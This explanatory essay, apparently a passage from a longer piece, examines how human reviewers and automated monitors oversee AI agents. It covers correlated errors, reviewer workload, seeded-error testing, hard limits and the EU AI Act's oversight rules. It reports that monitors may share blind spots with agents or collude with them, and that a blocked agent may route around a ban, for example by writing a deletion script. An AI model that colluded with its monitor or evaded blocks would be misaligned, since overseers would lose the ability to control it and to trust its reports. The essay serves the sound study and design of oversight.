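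Two copies of the same model, or models trained on similar data, are likely to make similar mistakes. If an agent mistakes an unsafe command for a safe one, its monitor may do the same. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use an economic model of advanced AI to argue that verifying AI with AI produces false confidence because both are likely to make similar mistakes.

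Human reviewers can also miss the same things a classifier misses. Anthropic's paid testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed may simply have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

An organisation can reduce the correlation by using a model from another developer, or by giving the screen system logs instead of the agent's account of its work. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a related suggestion from the economist Alex Moehring that a slightly weaker AI may help people more than the most accurate one if it uses information they do not already have.

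A second screen can still make the result worse if it raises many false alarms. In the example, adding an equally good, independent screen would raise the share of harmful actions sent to reviewers from 90% to 99%, but it would also raise the number of harmless ones from 41 a day to about 80. Reviewers would have 160 seconds per action instead of 288. Under the table's assumptions, they would catch 49% of the harmful actions they saw, and the system would stop 48% of all harmful actions instead of 63%. To avoid this, the organisation would have to add reviewers or let the screens block some actions without human review.

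### Better evidence and enough time

Making evidence quicker to inspect can help more than improving the screen. If the average time to find a problem fell from four minutes to two, reviewers with 288 seconds would catch 91% of the harmful actions they saw, and the system would stop 82% overall.

The evidence reviewers check has to come from somewhere other than the agent. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, the cart contained three items, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Similarly, a request to delete files should come with a list taken from the file system. Someone has to build such a display for each kind of action, and a polished one can give reviewers false confidence, as the researchers' improved display did.

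Reviewers also need protected time. If they have 288 seconds per action when the screen sends 50 actions a day, they have only 96 seconds per action on a day when it sends 150, and their catch rate falls from 70% to 33%. The organisation can prevent this by capping the number of actions reviewed per shift and making the rest wait. A compulsory timer is a poor substitute because a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else.

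Waiting for human review slows work down, so employers will be tempted to avoid it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They also note that if a serious incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. An organisation therefore needs to decide in advance when it will suspend the agents because of a growing queue.

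### A named reviewer who can stop the work

Naming one person for each case prevents reviewers from relying on one another, but if that person lacks the means to act, they mainly serve to take the blame. Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, being able to control it, and intervening in time. They recommend assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to make intervention worthwhile.

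Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The incident shows why authority matters, since a reviewer who can pause an agent first and investigate afterwards removes most of the danger in such a delay.

Reviewers who have the power to pause work will sometimes pause harmless work. The organisation should track needless pauses along with missed errors, for the same reason the insurer has to make its clerk answer for needless delays. But if managers punish every needless pause, reviewers will hesitate to pause work at all.

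### Limits that do not depend on attention

Some actions need no review because the agent is blocked from taking them. Engineers at Nuro configure Claude Code to refuse the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. At the healthcare company Garner Health, one manager prevents Claude Code from sending messages to other people without approval.

If such limits prevented half of the harmful actions in the example, about 1.9 would get through each day instead of 3.7, even if the reviewers and the screen were no better.

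A rule can fail because it covers only one way of doing something. An agent that cannot run a delete command may be able to write a script that deletes the same files. Pistillo and colleagues note that blocking usually stops a single action, and the agent can then keep looking for a way around it. Taking away the agent's database password is safer than banning particular commands because it closes many routes at once. Spending caps and backups that the agent cannot change work similarly.

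Limits also block legitimate work, so people will ask for exceptions. If they can grant themselves exceptions with one click, the limits will gradually disappear, as Claude Code's permission prompts have for many users. Requiring another person to approve each exception means relying on that person's attention again, but only for a few decisions.

### Running a seeded-error programme

The organisation in the example would have to plant harmful actions to find out that its screen captures 90% of them and that its reviewers catch 70% of those. Apollo Research, an outside tester, has planted failures in records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work for Apollo, found no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag. They want AI companies to test monitors and reviewers together, as American laboratories already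 do when they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

The planted actions should resemble the agents' real mistakes, so incidents and near misses are a good source. They must also be safe to approve, like the altered prompts in Anthropic's tester study. For each planted action, the organisation should record whether the screen flagged it, whether the reviewer opened the evidence, and what the reviewer decided.

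The number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error E at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / E²

Here r is the expected catch rate. The formula gives its largest answer when r is 50%, which makes that the safe assumption when nobody knows the rate. For a margin of ten percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96

A margin of error of five points requires 384 planted errors. Planting five a day in the reviewers' queue would produce 96 in about four working weeks, and would cut the time available for each case from 288 seconds to 262. But 96 errors would only give a figure for the reviewers as a group. If four reviewers handle 24 each, the margin for each reviewer is about 20 points.

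Errors planted in the review queue test only the reviewers. To test the whole system, the organisation has to plant errors among the agents' ordinary actions, before the screen. With the example's figures, the screen would miss about 10 of the 96 errors, and the reviewers would stop 60 of the rest and miss 26. A manager who knew only the total of 36 missed errors could not tell whether to improve the screen or the review.

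Reviewers should learn promptly which planted errors they missed and what would have revealed them. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) recommends giving people feedback on past decisions. Practice alone may not be enough. In an experiment described in an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn over several rounds to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. But confirming every correct approval could make reviewers less willing to report errors, as constant feedback did in the search experiments.

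A catch rate measured with planted errors will probably overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch, so it is safer to treat it as an upper limit. Reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, and planted errors can include only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

### When the AI is more capable than its reviewer

The example assumes that a reviewer with enough time would recognise any harmful action, but a more capable AI may produce work that takes longer to check. If finding a problem takes 20 minutes on average instead of four, reviewers with 288 seconds per case catch 21% of the harmful actions they see, and the whole system stops 19% of all harmful actions. Reviewers would need 24 minutes per case to catch 70% again, so they could handle only 10 cases a day instead of 50.

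Other errors may be beyond the reviewer however long the check lasts. The catch rate is then

d = k × (1 − e^(−t/κ))

where t is the time spent, κ is the average time needed to find an error the reviewer can recognise, and k is the share of errors the reviewer could ever recognise. If k is 30%, no amount of time or pay will raise the catch rate above 30%.

A less capable reviewer can also spoil good work. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a medical AI that is right 90% of the time and doctors who are right 80% of the time. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', they will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the AI will be right about 18 of those. If the doctor always has the final word, accuracy falls to 80%. If a further test correctly settles each disagreement instead, accuracy rises to 98%.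 A reviewer who knows less than the AI can therefore still help by showing where more evidence is needed.

Sometimes AI can produce work that is easy to check even though nobody could have done it or read it all. Pistillo and colleagues mention OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated text that would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read. Software verified the proof, so people only had to confirm that it proved the statement they cared about.

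A proof checker can't settle most decisions, such as whether a company should release a new model or which research it should pursue. Pistillo and colleagues expect flaws in high-level decisions like these to be harder to detect than flaws in narrow tasks.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap between what AI can do and what people can check will widen, because computing makes work cheaper to automate while checking still takes human time. Firms may then profit from using work that nobody has verified. Automation can also remove the junior jobs where future reviewers would have learned to recognise mistakes. These predictions are theoretical, but an organisation can guard against the loss of training by having people do some of the work themselves. The Wharton discussion includes a similar suggestion to take AI away occasionally so that people keep their skills.

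### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

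None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

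The AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias has the same weakness as a reminder to check carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat it as just a duty to send a notice. They add that the law mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the organisation using the system controls workload and staffing. That organisation must assign competent, trained reviewers with enough authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty should include helping reviewers avoid automation bias. Enforcement would be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves that the reviewer was biased.

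*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using an AI.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Under Article 14, a person can supervise a system and step in when necessary, which may protect people better than having someone approve each case. Article 14 therefore allows routing only some cases to a person, but a bank that does this with 5% of its loan decisions could still break Article 22 with the other 95% unless an exception applies.

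Regulators also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. Checklists are cheap, but a company can complete one without showing that its reviewers catch anything. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers know about the risks of automation bias. An employer could truthfully answer yes to both even if its reviewers approved every recommendation.

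Walter proposes testing human oversight for every high-risk use. The Parliament Magazine article, written before the law passed, goes further and calls for randomised trials as part of a system's approval. It says nobody should use a system in its current form if a trial shows that people cannot prevent its biases. The law does not include this requirement, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that European legislators will want to impose something so expensive on every high-risk system.

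Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, that a new version of the AI may need a new test, and that small firms may lack the necessary expertise. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer, such as whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair. A seeded-error programme would avoid some of the expense because it uses ordinary work and can continue after an update. It would also test reviewers under their real workload, whereas a provider's trial with rested volunteers could make the same system look much safer.

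### Whether to keep an approval that catches little

Even if tests show that reviewers catch only 14% of dangerous actions, about the same share as Anthropic's testers caught, the organisation could still have reasons to keep asking for the reviewers' approval.

One reason for human review is legitimacy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) associates human oversight with dignity, accountability and public trust, and *Better together* notes that legal scholars often justify it as a way to protect people's autonomy. Someone who is refused a loan may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

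Requiring approval can also help people learn. Reviewers who read an agent's proposals keep some understanding of the work, and developers learn what to fix from the proposals that reviewers reject.

Review with a low catch rate can also deter misconduct. An employee who uses an agent to submit a false expense claim risks exposure even if the reviewer catches only one such claim in seven. A low catch rate is more useful when harm is repeated. If each of ten harmful actions has an independent 14% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is about 78%, and one catch may be enough to shut the agent down. This helps little if the first action is irreversible, and deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

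The case against human approval is that it can make an AI system look safer than it is. In-Mind suggests that human oversight may lead people to trust an AI more than they should. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. Approvals also take time that reviewers could spend examining fewer cases more closely. If reviewers do not read what they approve, the benefits of learning are lost, and the process is hard to defend as legitimate once the public finds out.

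*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an alternative from the researcher Ben Green. Before using an AI system, an institution would have to justify it and submit it to democratic review. This would focus human judgement on one large decision instead of thousands of small ones. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. A review beforehand therefore cannot replace the ability to intervene later.

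The disagreement is partly about what human approval is for. An organisation can keep an approval step for legitimacy or learning, as long as it counts only the measured catch rate as protection against harm. For routine commands, a 14% catch rate seldom justifies interrupting someone hundreds of times a day. The case for requiring approval is stronger for a few decisions with severe or lasting consequences, where reviewers can spend hours on the evidence.

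Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will always leave to people, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a new model internally. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among these decisions to see how often people reject them. But such decisions are rare. A company that planted five flawed proposals a year would need about 19 years to collect 96, so it would have to add exercises based on past decisions or pool its results with other companies.
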